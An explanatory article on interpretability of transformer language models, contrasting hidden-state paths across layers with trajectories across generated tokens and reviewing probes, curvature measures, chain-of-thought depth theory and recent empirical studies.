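# Layer-wise analysis and generation trajectories in language models: why a property can appear in one and not the other

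## What does it mean to follow a model across layers or across tokens?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a decoding program picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. In each run, the network computes a vector, often of several thousand numbers, for each input token at each layer. These vectors are called hidden states. Much of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, treats hidden states as points in a high-dimensional space and tries to learn about the model from where the points lie and how they move.

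We can follow a model's hidden states across layers or across tokens. Layer-wise analysis takes one input and follows its hidden states from layer to layer within a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from first layer to last. Following them across tokens means staying at one layer and tracking the hidden states from token to token while the model writes its reply. Researchers have found some properties in one direction but not in the other. Both kinds of path are usually called a "trajectory", which makes the results harder to compare because two papers with nearly the same title can study different things.

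### From a prompt to a reply

The models in this literature are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT, Llama and Qwen. The 2020 post *interpreting GPT* describes the largest version of GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table turns each input token into a vector of 1,600 numbers, which passes through 48 layers that each return a vector of the same size. The model then multiplies the final vector by the transpose of the embedding table to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

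No layer starts afresh. Each computes an update and adds it to the vector it received, which *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The running sum is called the residual stream. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, and each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

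The GPT-2 post shows what the accumulation looks like from outside. Its author applied the model's final output step to the vectors of intermediate layers, a trick known as the logit lens, and so got the guess the model would have made had it stopped there. The test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million"; by the last layer the top guess had turned into a comma. (The right answer was "billion".)

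Once the last layer has produced probabilities at the final prompt token, the decoding program selects the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after sharpening them. The selected token becomes the input at a new position, and the next forward pass begins. The software caches intermediate results for all earlier positions, so each new pass computes only the new position.

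### Hidden states as a grid

Write h(ℓ, t) for the hidden state at layer ℓ and token position t, with layer 0 for the embedding. A toy model with three layers receives the prompt "2 + 2 =" and replies "4 .", which gives a grid of 24 hidden states:

| | 2 | + | 2 | = | 4 (reply) | . (reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 3 | h(3,1) | h(3,2) | h(3,3) | h(3,4) | h(3,5) | h(3,6) |
| layer 2 | h(2,1) | h(2,2) | h(2,3) | h(2,4) | h(2,5) | h(2,6) |
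| layer 1 | h(1,1) | h(1,2) | h(1,3) | h(1,4) | h(1,5) | h(1,6) |
| layer 0 | h(0,1) | h(0,2) | h(0,3) | h(0,4) | h(0,5) | h(0,6) |

A layer path is a column, which holds the hidden states at one token position from the first layer to the last. A generation trajectory is the part of a row that covers the reply's tokens, such as h(2,5) and h(2,6).

The model computes h(ℓ, t) from the hidden states one layer down, at position t and all positions before it. The lower of two neighbours in a column is therefore a direct input to the upper one, while neighbours in a row have no direct connection. As *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) explains, what the network computes at one layer is available only to the layers above it, so h(2,5) can affect h(2,6) only through the token that the decoding program picks after position 5. The two states resemble each other mainly because they are computed from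 almost the same hidden states in the layer below. It is useful to describe a sequence of measurements along a row as a state "moving", but the model doesn't carry a single vector from token to token.

Four objects in this grid matter for what follows. The prompt-final state is the hidden state at the last prompt token, h(ℓ, 4) in the toy case, before the model has written any of its reply. The layer path is a whole column, and its length is fixed for a given model (49 points in the largest GPT-2, counting the embedding). A reading trajectory is a row, or part of one, over text supplied to the model. A generation trajectory is a row over tokens the model wrote, and it grows with the reply, from a handful of points to tens of thousands.

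These can overlap. For example, the prompt-final state at layer 2 is also a point on the layer path at position 4. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) also treats the prompt-final state as the first point of the generation trajectory. This is reasonable because each top-layer hidden state predicts the next token, so the state over "=" produces "4".

### Replaying a finished reply

A researcher can recover a generation trajectory after the model has finished writing by joining the prompt and the reply into one text and running the network over it in a single forward pass. This produces the same hidden states as the original generation.

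Adding later tokens to a text cannot change an earlier state, because attention at each position uses only that position and the ones before it. At layer 0, the state at position t depends only on the token at t and its place in the text. Each higher layer computes the state at t from the previous layer's states up to t, so at every layer that state depends only on tokens up to t. Sampling adds chance to the choice of tokens, but the chosen tokens determine the states.

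The match is exact except for numerical error, since hardware may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles many positions at once. It also depends on using the same weights and exactly the same tokens, including any template or system prompt around the conversation. Storing a reply as plain text and splitting it into tokens again can produce different tokens without raising an error.

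Both methods are in use. Anderson generated chains of thought (replies in which the model writes out intermediate steps) with two Llama models and then replayed them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) saved hidden states during decoding and report that this slowed generation substantially. The choice of method should not affect the states.

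Reading and generation trajectories differ in whether the model being studied chose the tokens itself. Text written by a different language model therefore still produces a reading trajectory. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, for example, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write step-by-step logical arguments and fed them to Qwen and Llama models. The paper states that it studies understanding and leaves generation aside. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) is easier to misread because it describes smooth paths for "correct generations". Its method joins a question to each of several ready-made candidate answers and runs the model over the result, so these are also reading trajectories.

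An experiment by Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, comes close to isolating the effect of token choice. They cut 5,815 human-written sentences to ten tokens each, then gave a GPT-2 model the first three tokens of each and had it generate the other seven by greedy decoding. The same network processed both versions, which differed only in the last seven tokens, and the paths over the model's versions bent less. But greedy decoding favours predictable words, and Hosseini and Fedorenko also found that more predictable human-written sentences have straighter paths in the middle layers. The difference may therefore reflect the text's predictability more than the fact that the model generated it.

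The choice of token also matters when a study samples several replies. Gjølbye and colleagues sampled five replies from each model on each problem. Each model therefore has five generation trajectories per problem but only one prompt-final state, so the differences between the replies cannot be found in that state.

### How to measure a state or a path

The simplest tool ignores paths altogether. A probe is a small classifier or regression that someone trains to predict a property from hidden states. Gjølbye and colleagues, for instance, predicted the difficulty of a problem from the prompt-final state with ridge regression, which picks a weight vector w and a constant b to minimise

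Σ (y(i) − w·h(i) − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where y(i) is the difficulty of problem i, h(i) its hidden state, and λ a penalty that keeps the weights small. They scored the probe on problems it had not trained on. A property is decodable, in the sense used from here on, if a stated kind of probe can predict it on such held-out data. The qualifier is needed: failure of a linear probe leaves open that a more flexible one would succeed.

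Probe accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, trained probes to recognise which step of a mathematical solution a model was about to begin. When they shuffled the labels, leaving nothing to learn, average accuracy was still 0.59. With the correct labels, the probes scored between 0.83 and 0.93 at the best layer on replies without a prescribed format.

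Pooling combines the hidden states of several tokens into one vector, usually their average. For a set S of token positions,

y = (1/|S|) · Σ h(ℓ, i), summed over the positions i in S

A single or pooled hidden state is a static representation that does not preserve the order in which an observer would encounter the points along a trajectory.

Velocity, the difference between successive states, depends on their order. Along a row it is v(t) = h(ℓ, t+1) − h(ℓ, t). Along a column it is h(ℓ+1, t) − h(ℓ, t), which by the residual formula is what that layer added. Damirchi and colleagues instead call this difference the displacement and use "velocity" for its length, a single number with no direction.

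Menger curvature measures how sharply a path bends at three successive points A, B and C. It is one divided by the radius R of the circle that passes through them:

c(A, B, C) = 1/R = 4 · area(ABC) / (|AB| · |BC| · |AC|)

The area of the triangle with vertices A, B and C is ½ √(‖u‖²‖v‖² − (u·v)²), where u = B − A and v = C − A. The formula uses only inner products, so it works in any number of dimensions.

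Hosseini and Fedorenko define curvature differently, as the angle between successive steps. If a path goes one unit east and then one unit north, the angle is 90 degrees and the Menger curvature is √2, about 1.41. If both steps are ten times as long, the angle is still 90 degrees, but the Menger curvature falls to 0.14. A change in the typical distance between hidden states can therefore look like a change in bending under Menger curvature without affecting the angle. Damirchi and colleagues use the cosine of the angle. They describe higher values as more abrupt turns, but the cosine is highest when the path is straight, so higher values mean gentler turns.

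Directness compares where a path ends up with how far it travelled. For states h(0) to h(T) at one layer,

D = ‖h(T) − h(0)‖ / Σ ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖, summed over t from 0 to T−1

It is 1 for a straight path and approaches 0 for one that wanders and ends near its start. Its value also depends on the number of steps, which is a serious problem when replies differ in length.

Two paths through the same four points on a line show how these measures differ. The first path visits the points in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, and the second visits them in the order 0, 2, 1, 3.

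| | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| mean of the points | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| distance between endpoints | 3 | 3 |
| velocities | +1, +1, +1 | +2, −1, +2 |
| path length | 3 | 5 |
| directness | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| angle between successive velocities | 0° | 180° |
| Menger curvature | 0 | 0 |

A probe given only the mean or only the two endpoints could not distinguish these paths, but directness can. Menger curvature cannot, because three points on a line span no area, so a path that doubles back on itself scores zero, the same as one that goes straight ahead.

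The example reorders points that stay fixed. This is impossible inside a transformer, where each state depends on everything before it, so changing the order of the words also changes the states.

Generation trajectories tend to double back. Anderson computed the cosine between successive velocities in trajectories from law, science, code and mathematics, and found an average near −0.4 in all four, for models of both 8 and 70 billion parameters. He interprets this as a sign of an oscillation built into transformers. But points drawn independently around a fixed centre in a high-dimensional space would give about −0.5, because a move away from the centre tends to be followed by a move back. The figure alone is therefore weak evidence for an organised oscillation.

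### Choices in extracting a trajectory

Studies rarely keep the whole grid of hidden states. The largest models that Gjølbye and colleagues examined have 64 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers, and replies were limited to 32,768 tokens. Storing every hidden state for one reply of that length would take about 10.7 billion numbers, or some 21 gigabytes at two bytes each. Even with most of the data discarded, their archive takes up about 3 terabytes. Researchers therefore have to choose what to keep, and their choices affect the results.

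The first choice is which layer to study. Zhou and colleagues used only the final layer, as did Anderson. Gjølbye and colleagues took five evenly spaced layers and reported the median, which keeps the result from depending on one lucky choice of layer but can also hide an effect that appears in only one.

Studies also differ in which token states they keep. Gjølbye and colleagues kept every tenth token. Sun and colleagues kept the state just before each "Step" marker and one more before the final answer, which reduces a solution of any length to a few points with comparable meanings. This choice can change how direct a path looks. The path 0, 2, 1, 3 has a directness of 0.6, but keeping only its first and last points raises that to 1.0. Dropping intermediate points can shorten a path but never lengthen it, so coarser sampling makes paths look at least as direct, as long as the endpoints stay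 the same.

A trajectory also needs a start and an end. Reasoning models (models trained to write long chains of thought before answering) often put the chain of thought between special markers, which makes it easy to separate from the answer. Ordinary instruction-tuned models have no such markers, so Gjølbye and colleagues cut their output at the first sign of an answer: a block of code, a boxed result, or the word "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", depending on the task. They also compared different cuts with the full output and found that the choice mattered mainly for the ordinary models. The correlation between directness and difficulty moved by 0.009 on average for the reasoning models and by 0.090 for the others, with a largest shift of 0.221.

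A point on a trajectory can represent a token, a word or a whole sentence. Zhou and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a reasoning step. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026), which relates model states to the effort of human readers, takes the last token of each word. Averaging smooths out variation between neighbouring tokens but also removes any order within the sentence. The state at a single late token keeps detail that averaging would remove and draws on earlier words through attention, but it may reflect a full stop or a line break as much as the preceding thought. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) averages over all tokens of the prompt at every layer to avoid artefacts of position and to compare prompts of different lengths. Damirchi and colleagues tried several of these options in their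 own setting, including the last token alone and an average over tokens, and found that each did worse than keeping everything.

### Two senses of "trajectory"

"Trajectory" can mean a path through a model's layers. The metaphor study follows a single word such as "crushed" from its embedding to the last layer, once in a literal sentence and once in a figurative one, and calls the result a residual trajectory. This is a layer path in the strict sense, but other papers use "trajectory" more broadly. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) follows the hidden states of the whole text so far through the layers together, as one object. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) averages over every place in a corpus where a given word comes next, so its trajectory of "dog" uses the states at preceding words such as "the" and "her".

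In the other sense, a trajectory is movement through text, and researchers often compute it at several layers and compare the results. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, record the last token's state at every layer and every inference step. They treat the sequence within each layer as one trajectory and examine how its dimensionality changes with depth. Damirchi and colleagues compute the differences between layers for each token and join them, token after token, into one long sequence, which fits neither sense.

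| Study | What the path runs over | Whose text | One point per |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* | layers | supplied | layer, for one word |
| *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* | layers | supplied | layer, averaged over the prompt |
| Damirchi and colleagues | layers, then tokens | supplied | layer and token |
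| Hosseini and Fedorenko | tokens | supplied; in one experiment partly the model's own | token |
| Zhou and colleagues | reasoning steps | supplied | step, averaged |
| Sun and colleagues | reasoning steps | the model's own | step, single token |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | tokens | the model's own | tenth token |
| Anderson | tokens | the model's own | token |
| Ma and colleagues | inference steps | the model's own | step, last token |

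Specialists also confuse paths across layers with paths across tokens. In their survey of earlier work, Gjølbye and colleagues group Hosseini and Fedorenko, Zhou and colleagues, and Damirchi and colleagues together as studies of a single token's path across layers, which is wrong for the first two. Hosseini and Fedorenko measure angles between neighbouring words at one layer, then check how those angles change with depth. Their path runs across words, and they use layers only for comparison, which the phrase "straightening across layers" makes easy to miss. Zhou and colleagues study only the final layer.

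Few studies track hidden states both across layers and across tokens on the same text. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) does so for stories given to a model, and reports that hidden states follow a straighter path at the ends of sentences, both from token to token and from layer to layer.

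## Why can a property appear on one path and not on the other?

Suppose a probe on the prompt-final state fails to predict whether a model will answer correctly, while a probe halfway through the reply succeeds. These two scores alone fit four explanations. The information may have arisen as the model wrote, either because the decoding program draws tokens at random or because the problem needs more consecutive steps than one forward pass has. The property might instead lie in how the states change, which no single state has to record. Or the information might have been there from the start, in a form or place that the first probe missed.

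### Outcomes that sampling decides

Since all replies to a prompt share one prompt-final state, that state can at best reveal how often the model succeeds.

Suppose a model answers half of a set of prompts correctly 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, with the same number of replies to each prompt. Suppose also that a probe reads each prompt's success rate from the prompt-final state without error. Researchers often score such a probe by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

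The easy prompts produce 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so a random success and a random failure can pair up in four ways:

| Success comes from | Failure comes from | Probability | Contribution to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy prompt | hard prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| easy prompt | easy prompt | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| hard prompt | hard prompt | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| hard prompt | easy prompt | 0.04 | 0 |

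The AUROC over all replies is 0.80. But replies to the same prompt all have the same score, so every comparison among them is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50. A better probe would not help, since this one already makes no errors. If we code success as 1 and failure as 0, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 lies between prompts and 0.16 between replies to the same prompt. No measurement on the prompt can explain the variance between replies to the same prompt, which is almost two thirds of the total.

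Predicting which prompts a model tends to get right is easily confused with predicting which of its replies to a given prompt are right. A prompt-final state can only help with the first. A generation trajectory could help with either, but a single AUROC over all replies doesn't show which. If hard prompts lead to longer and more winding replies, a measure of winding will predict failure across prompts even if it can't separate correct from incorrect replies to the same prompt.

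Suppose the model starts replying to one of the easy prompts and chooses with equal probability between method A, which always works, and method B, which works 60% of the time. Its average success rate is still 80%. Once the model has committed to a method, a probe can give replies that use method A a higher score, which raises the AUROC among replies to this prompt from 0.50 to 0.81. This increase comes from information that arose during generation.

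Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured how much the outcome could still change at different points in a reply. They collected replies by two Qwen3 reasoning models to hard mathematics problems, cut each reply into steps of at least 400 tokens, and had the model continue from selected steps, usually 8 or 16 times. The share of continuations that end in a correct answer estimates the probability of success given the text so far. In more than half of the failed replies, this share never rose above 10% at the points they checked, so sampling had little influence on those failures. In the remaining failed replies, it was above 10% at one or more points. These proportions would presumably be different for easier problems.

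They also looked for a point of no return, the first step from which the success rate stays at or below 10% for the rest of the reply. Suppose the rate drops to 5% at step ten. In one continuation, the model corrects its mistake and the rate climbs back to 60%. In another, the rate never rises above 10% again. Step ten is the point of no return only in the second reply, but the two replies are identical up to that step, so no probe that uses only the text so far could tell them apart.

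Such gaps can also arise without sampling. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one reply, so the prompt determines the outcome, but predicting that outcome may take as much computation as generating the reply.

### How a result travels through the grid

In the toy grid for "2 + 2 =", suppose the model works out the sum at layer 2 of the "=" position, in h(2,4). Since results pass only to higher layers, h(3,5) is the only state at the next position that can use h(2,4) directly. Similarly, a 48-layer model has only eight layers left to work on a result that forms at layer 40, even a thousand tokens later. *Full-bandwidth transformer* calls this "depth-frozen".

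No layer lies above h(3,4), so no later position reads it. From h(3,4), only the token "4" reaches position 5, where it enters at the bottom as h(0,5). With GPT-2's vocabulary, a token can carry at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, whereas the hidden state that produced it consists of 1,600 numbers.

A property can be detectable in the upper part of a layer path but not in the reply. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 in one forward pass and 0.99 in another, and the program picks "4" both times. The top-layer states differ, but the token is the same. Later positions can recover the difference in confidence only if the lower layers already contained some information about it.

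Some experimental designs feed information from high layers back to lower layers at later positions. The full-bandwidth transformer combines the previous top-layer state with the sampled token and uses the result as the next input. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets every layer draw on the same layer and all deeper layers at the previous position. This raised average accuracy on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0% in a 4-billion-parameter model. In such models, a high-layer result can influence later low-layer states without appearing in the text.

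### Problems that need more serial steps than one forward pass has

A person given five cups in a row and 100 instructions for rearranging them would find the final order by carrying out the instructions one at a time. A model can do the same if it writes down the order after each instruction, which takes at least one forward pass per instruction. If it has to answer immediately, it must work out the final order within the layers of a single forward pass.

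Each layer can handle more than one instruction. Two neighbouring instructions can be combined into one, so a network could reduce eight instructions to four, then two, then one, in three rounds. For some operations, such as adding numbers, a few rounds are enough for a list of any length. Complexity theorists believe this is not true of rearrangements of five objects. If they are right, a network with a fixed number of layers will fail once the list is long enough.

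*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this argument. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can compute only what a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute in a fixed number of rounds. With T intermediate tokens, a suitable model of this kind can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The proof constructs the model so that each token it writes is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's inputs from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part combines them. The written value then enters the next forward pass at layer 0, so every layer can use it.

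Very short chains add nothing in this setting. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, there are few enough possible chains for a circuit to try them all in parallel.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if the length of its chain grows in proportion to the input. A finite-state machine reads symbols one by one and moves between a finite number of internal states. The cup problem is one that such a machine can solve. With chains of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem that would benefit from chains of logarithmic length.

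Both papers' theorems assume a fixed number of layers and an input that grows without limit, so they don't show that a particular model must fail at a particular length. Li and colleagues allow different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with length. Their constructions also use a modified normalisation step and idealised attention, which gives equal weight to the positions it selects and skips the current one. The claim that the cup problem can't be solved without a chain depends on the unproven conjecture that fixed-depth circuits with counting gates (the class TC⁰) are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length (NC¹). Even where suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

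Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Some of these models were trained to predict the intermediate orders at every position but could not read them back as input, and they also did poorly. This makes it unlikely that a chain helps only by supplying more training signal. In the chain condition, however, Li and colleagues saved computation by supplying the correct chain and measuring how often the model predicted every token of it, rather than having the model generate the chain itself.

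In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how far small networks can get in a single pass. They used 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements and trained the networks to output the running result at every position. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track for about 8, 30 and 110 instructions respectively. Networks that wrote out a chain solved every length tested, up to 128. Replacing the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Filler adds columns to the grid but returns no results to the bottom layer, so the number of tokens in a reply is a poor measure of how many serial steps the model took.

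Their theory also applies to any method that runs the model a fixed number of times and adds a little computation of fixed depth, such as a small probe on the model's state at the end of the prompt. On a long enough cup problem, no such probe should beat guessing, whichever layer it uses, even though every instruction is in the prompt. Once the model has written its chain, one more pass is enough to read off the answer. If a problem is short enough to fit within the layers, the model can form and use intermediate results inside a single forward pass, so that they appear in the layers but not in the reply, which contains only the answer.

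Failure without a chain does not prove that a problem is too deep. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same task in words. Without a chain, none scored above 3%, even with only four instructions. But the models did equally badly on a variant equivalent to addition modulo 60, which a shallow circuit can solve. They may never have learned a shortcut that their depth would allow.

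For models in actual use, the limit on serial computation is also fairly high. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the longest chain of dependent elementary operations between one token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at maximum input length, the bound is 4,490 operations with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion. Input length makes little difference. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so going from one token to 131,072 adds only 340 operations. The bounds describe what the architecture permits, and a trained model may use far less. Still, they suggest that limited depth is a good explanation for late appearance only when a property depends on a long sequence of intermediate results, which the language or topic of a reply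 probably does not.

Unwritten computation can be deeper in other architectures. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a model passing hidden states back as input can extend its unwritten computation with every token. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times per token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. The paper cites reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be looped, although OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the model's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's.

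### Properties of order and change

Suppose a model is choosing between answers A and B, and one coordinate of its hidden state is +1 when A leads and −1 when B leads. A researcher records this coordinate in the middle and at the end of each reply, and wants to know whether the leading answer changed. Four patterns are equally common:

| Middle | End | Did the leader change? | Average | Velocity |
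|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | no | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 0 | +2 |

At either point, +1 and −1 are equally common whether or not the leader changed, so a probe on one state can do no better than chance. The size of the velocity separates the two groups perfectly. The average would also work, but only with a probe that can pick out values near zero. A linear probe would fail because it can only separate high values from low ones.

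The example assumes that the model stores no information about the change. A real transformer might, because attention at the end of a reply can draw on states from the middle. If an upper layer at the last token compares those states with the final one, the change can be detected from a single state. Whether a property is found only in the movement between states therefore has to be tested, and the answer can differ between models.

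Two forward passes can also reach the same answer by different paths through the layers. The answer might become the top prediction at layer 10 in one pass and at layer 40 in the other, even if the final states are similar and the tokens identical.

Shuffling a reply's text is only an indirect test of whether the order of its hidden states matters, because it also changes the states themselves. He et al. shuffled finished chains of thought on mathematics problems and had the models answer from the result. Moving whole sentences around changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens hurt accuracy as much as removing the chain, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. The experiment leaves open whether the order of the original states carried any extra information.

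### Information that the probe misses

Suppose a user mentions early in a prompt that she lives in Oslo, then asks for a letter of complaint. Attention can retrieve the city from the tokens where she mentioned it, so the model can write the letter without first copying the city into the state at the last prompt token. A probe might therefore fail to find the city at that token but find it 200 tokens into the reply, just before the model writes the address. The city would seem to have emerged during generation, although it was available throughout.

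The type of probe can also make a property seem to appear on one path and not on the other. Suppose one coordinate is −1 for easy problems, 0 for medium ones and +1 for hard ones, with easy and hard problems equally common. A linear probe for "medium" can only rank problems up or down this scale, so a medium problem ranks above half of the easy and hard problems and below the other half, which gives an AUROC of 0.50. A probe that squares the coordinate first can reach an AUROC of 1.

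Results can also depend on how a probe is trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on hidden states from the same two layers of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They applied both to failed replies, some of which had passed a point of no return while others remained recoverable to the end. Between a reply of each kind, one probe gave the unrecoverable reply the higher predicted chance of success with probability 0.76, and the other did so with probability 0.40. The probes differed in their training labels and in several other respects, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. A researcher who had trained only one probe could easily have mistaken its ordering for a fact about the model.

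In another test by Subhnil and colleagues, a classifier distinguished types of failure better from transcoder activations than from the hidden states at the same layers. A transcoder represents a feed-forward layer's computation as a wider vector that is mostly zeros. In this test, the vector was 40 to 64 times as wide as the hidden states. The researchers suspect the extra width explains part of the advantage, but they did not test a random encoding of equal width.

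The final layer may be a particularly poor place to look for some properties. It is used to predict the next token, and training does not directly favor keeping any other information there. Xiong and colleagues provide indirect evidence from models that feed one hidden state from the previous token back into the input. They varied which block of layers supplied that state. The best source was block 7 of 8 in one model and block 8 of 10 in another, and using the final block instead raised the prediction loss by 0.0044 and 0.0041 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). These differences are small and come from single runs, but they fit the idea that useful information fades towards the output.

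### One vector is not the model's full state

In a dynamical system, the present state determines the next one, or at least its probabilities. The final-layer path of a reply doesn't meet this definition, although it is natural to describe it in these terms, perhaps as a point moving towards an attractor. It fails because each final-layer state influences the next only through the sampled token.

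Two prompts could ask for the same proof, one to be signed "Anna" and the other "Ben". Halfway through the proof, the next-token probabilities and the final-layer states could be the same under both prompts. The replies would still end differently because the model can attend to the name in the prompt when it writes the signature. The shared final-layer state alone would therefore not be enough to predict the signature.

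The whole prefix, meaning the prompt and all reply tokens so far, determines how generation continues. Merrill and Sabharwal define generation as a function from the prefix to the next token, applied again each time the prefix grows. An equivalent description uses the newest token and the cached keys and values, which are vectors that attention computes from the hidden states below each layer. Together, these contain everything the next forward pass needs. In the largest GPT-2, each token has a key and a value of 1,600 numbers each at every one of the 48 layers, for a total of 153,600 numbers. After 1,000 tokens, the cache holds about 154 million numbers, while the latest final-layer state holds 1,600.

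Geometric measurements on the final layer, such as those of Zhou and colleagues or Anderson, still validly describe those states, but stronger inferences from them fail. In a deterministic dynamical system with a fixed rule, two paths that reach the same state stay together, but two final-layer paths can meet and then separate even under greedy decoding. A map fitted from each final-layer state to the next might predict well on average, but its errors could come from the part of the state missing from the final layer and look like randomness.

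A single layer path isn't self-contained either, because attention brings in information from other positions at every layer. The hidden states at all positions of the prefix together do determine the hidden states at the next layer, although each layer applies a different rule.

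## Does some structure show in movement and not in position?

Logical structure is the main candidate. Zhou and colleagues gave language models step-by-step arguments and compared the paths of the models' hidden states. When arguments had the same logical form but different subject matter, their paths lay far apart but moved and bent in similar ways. They conclude that logic governs a path's velocity, while topic and language determine its position.

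### Thirty arguments in eighty versions each

GPT-5 first wrote 30 logical skeletons in symbols, each with 8 to 16 steps. It then rewrote every skeleton for 20 topics, such as weather and finance, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. That makes 2,400 texts. The paper gives a total of 2,430, and the extra 30 may be the symbolic skeletons themselves. Here are three steps from a nine-step skeleton, slightly shortened:

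| Step | Skeleton | Weather | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | If moisture converges over the city, thunderclouds develop | If the firm's interest coverage exceeds 3.0, it can pay its interest |
| 5 | A | Moisture is converging over the city | The firm's interest coverage exceeds 3.0 |
| 6 | B (from 1 and 5) | From 1 and 5, thunderclouds develop | The firm can pay its interest (from 1 and 5) |

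Zhou and colleagues averaged the final-layer states within each step, so a nine-step argument became a path of nine points, with eight velocities and seven values of Menger curvature. For any two paths, they computed the cosine between positions, the cosine between velocities, and the correlation between the two series of curvature values. They averaged each measure over texts that share a skeleton, a topic or a language. As a baseline, they shuffled the steps of each argument before the model read it.

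The results for Qwen3 0.6B, the only model with a shuffled baseline, were:

| | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Position, steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Velocity, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The pattern held in all six models, which ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Sharing a logical skeleton always gave the lowest similarity in position and the highest in velocity and curvature. Similarity scores for shared logic ranged from 0.15 to 0.19 for velocity and from 0.46 to 0.58 for curvature, while no score for shared topic or language exceeded 0.09 for velocity or 0.17 for curvature.

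All of these trajectories were recorded while models read text. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, without studying generation, they can't relate their measures to whether a model answers correctly. Their results also don't establish whether the trajectories would be similar when a model generates its own reasoning.

The position scores are also weaker evidence about topic than the paper's summary suggests. The same-topic score is only 0.04 higher than the same-logic score here, and 0.02 to 0.04 higher across the six models. The same-language score is much larger, and language affects the other two scores. Each text shares its logical skeleton with 79 others, 19 of which are in the same language. If the scores are plain averages over pairs, and those 19 are as similar to the text as same-language texts usually are (0.85), they contribute 0.20 of the same-logic score of 0.26. On the same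 assumptions, same-language pairs contribute 0.21 of the same-topic score of 0.30.

The same arithmetic strengthens the curvature result. Even if every same-language pair correlated perfectly, those pairs could contribute only 0.24 to the curvature score of 0.53. The pairs in different languages must therefore have an average correlation of at least 0.38, so shared vocabulary within one language can't be the whole explanation. The velocity score of 0.17 is too low to support the same conclusion, because strong similarity within each language and none between languages could produce it.

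### Absent from position, or just outweighed?

Positions can contain traces of logic even when the position score is low. In a simple example, each hidden state is the sum of a topic vector of length 3 and a step vector of length 1, at right angles to each other. Vectors for different topics are orthogonal, as are vectors for different kinds of step. Every state then has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10.

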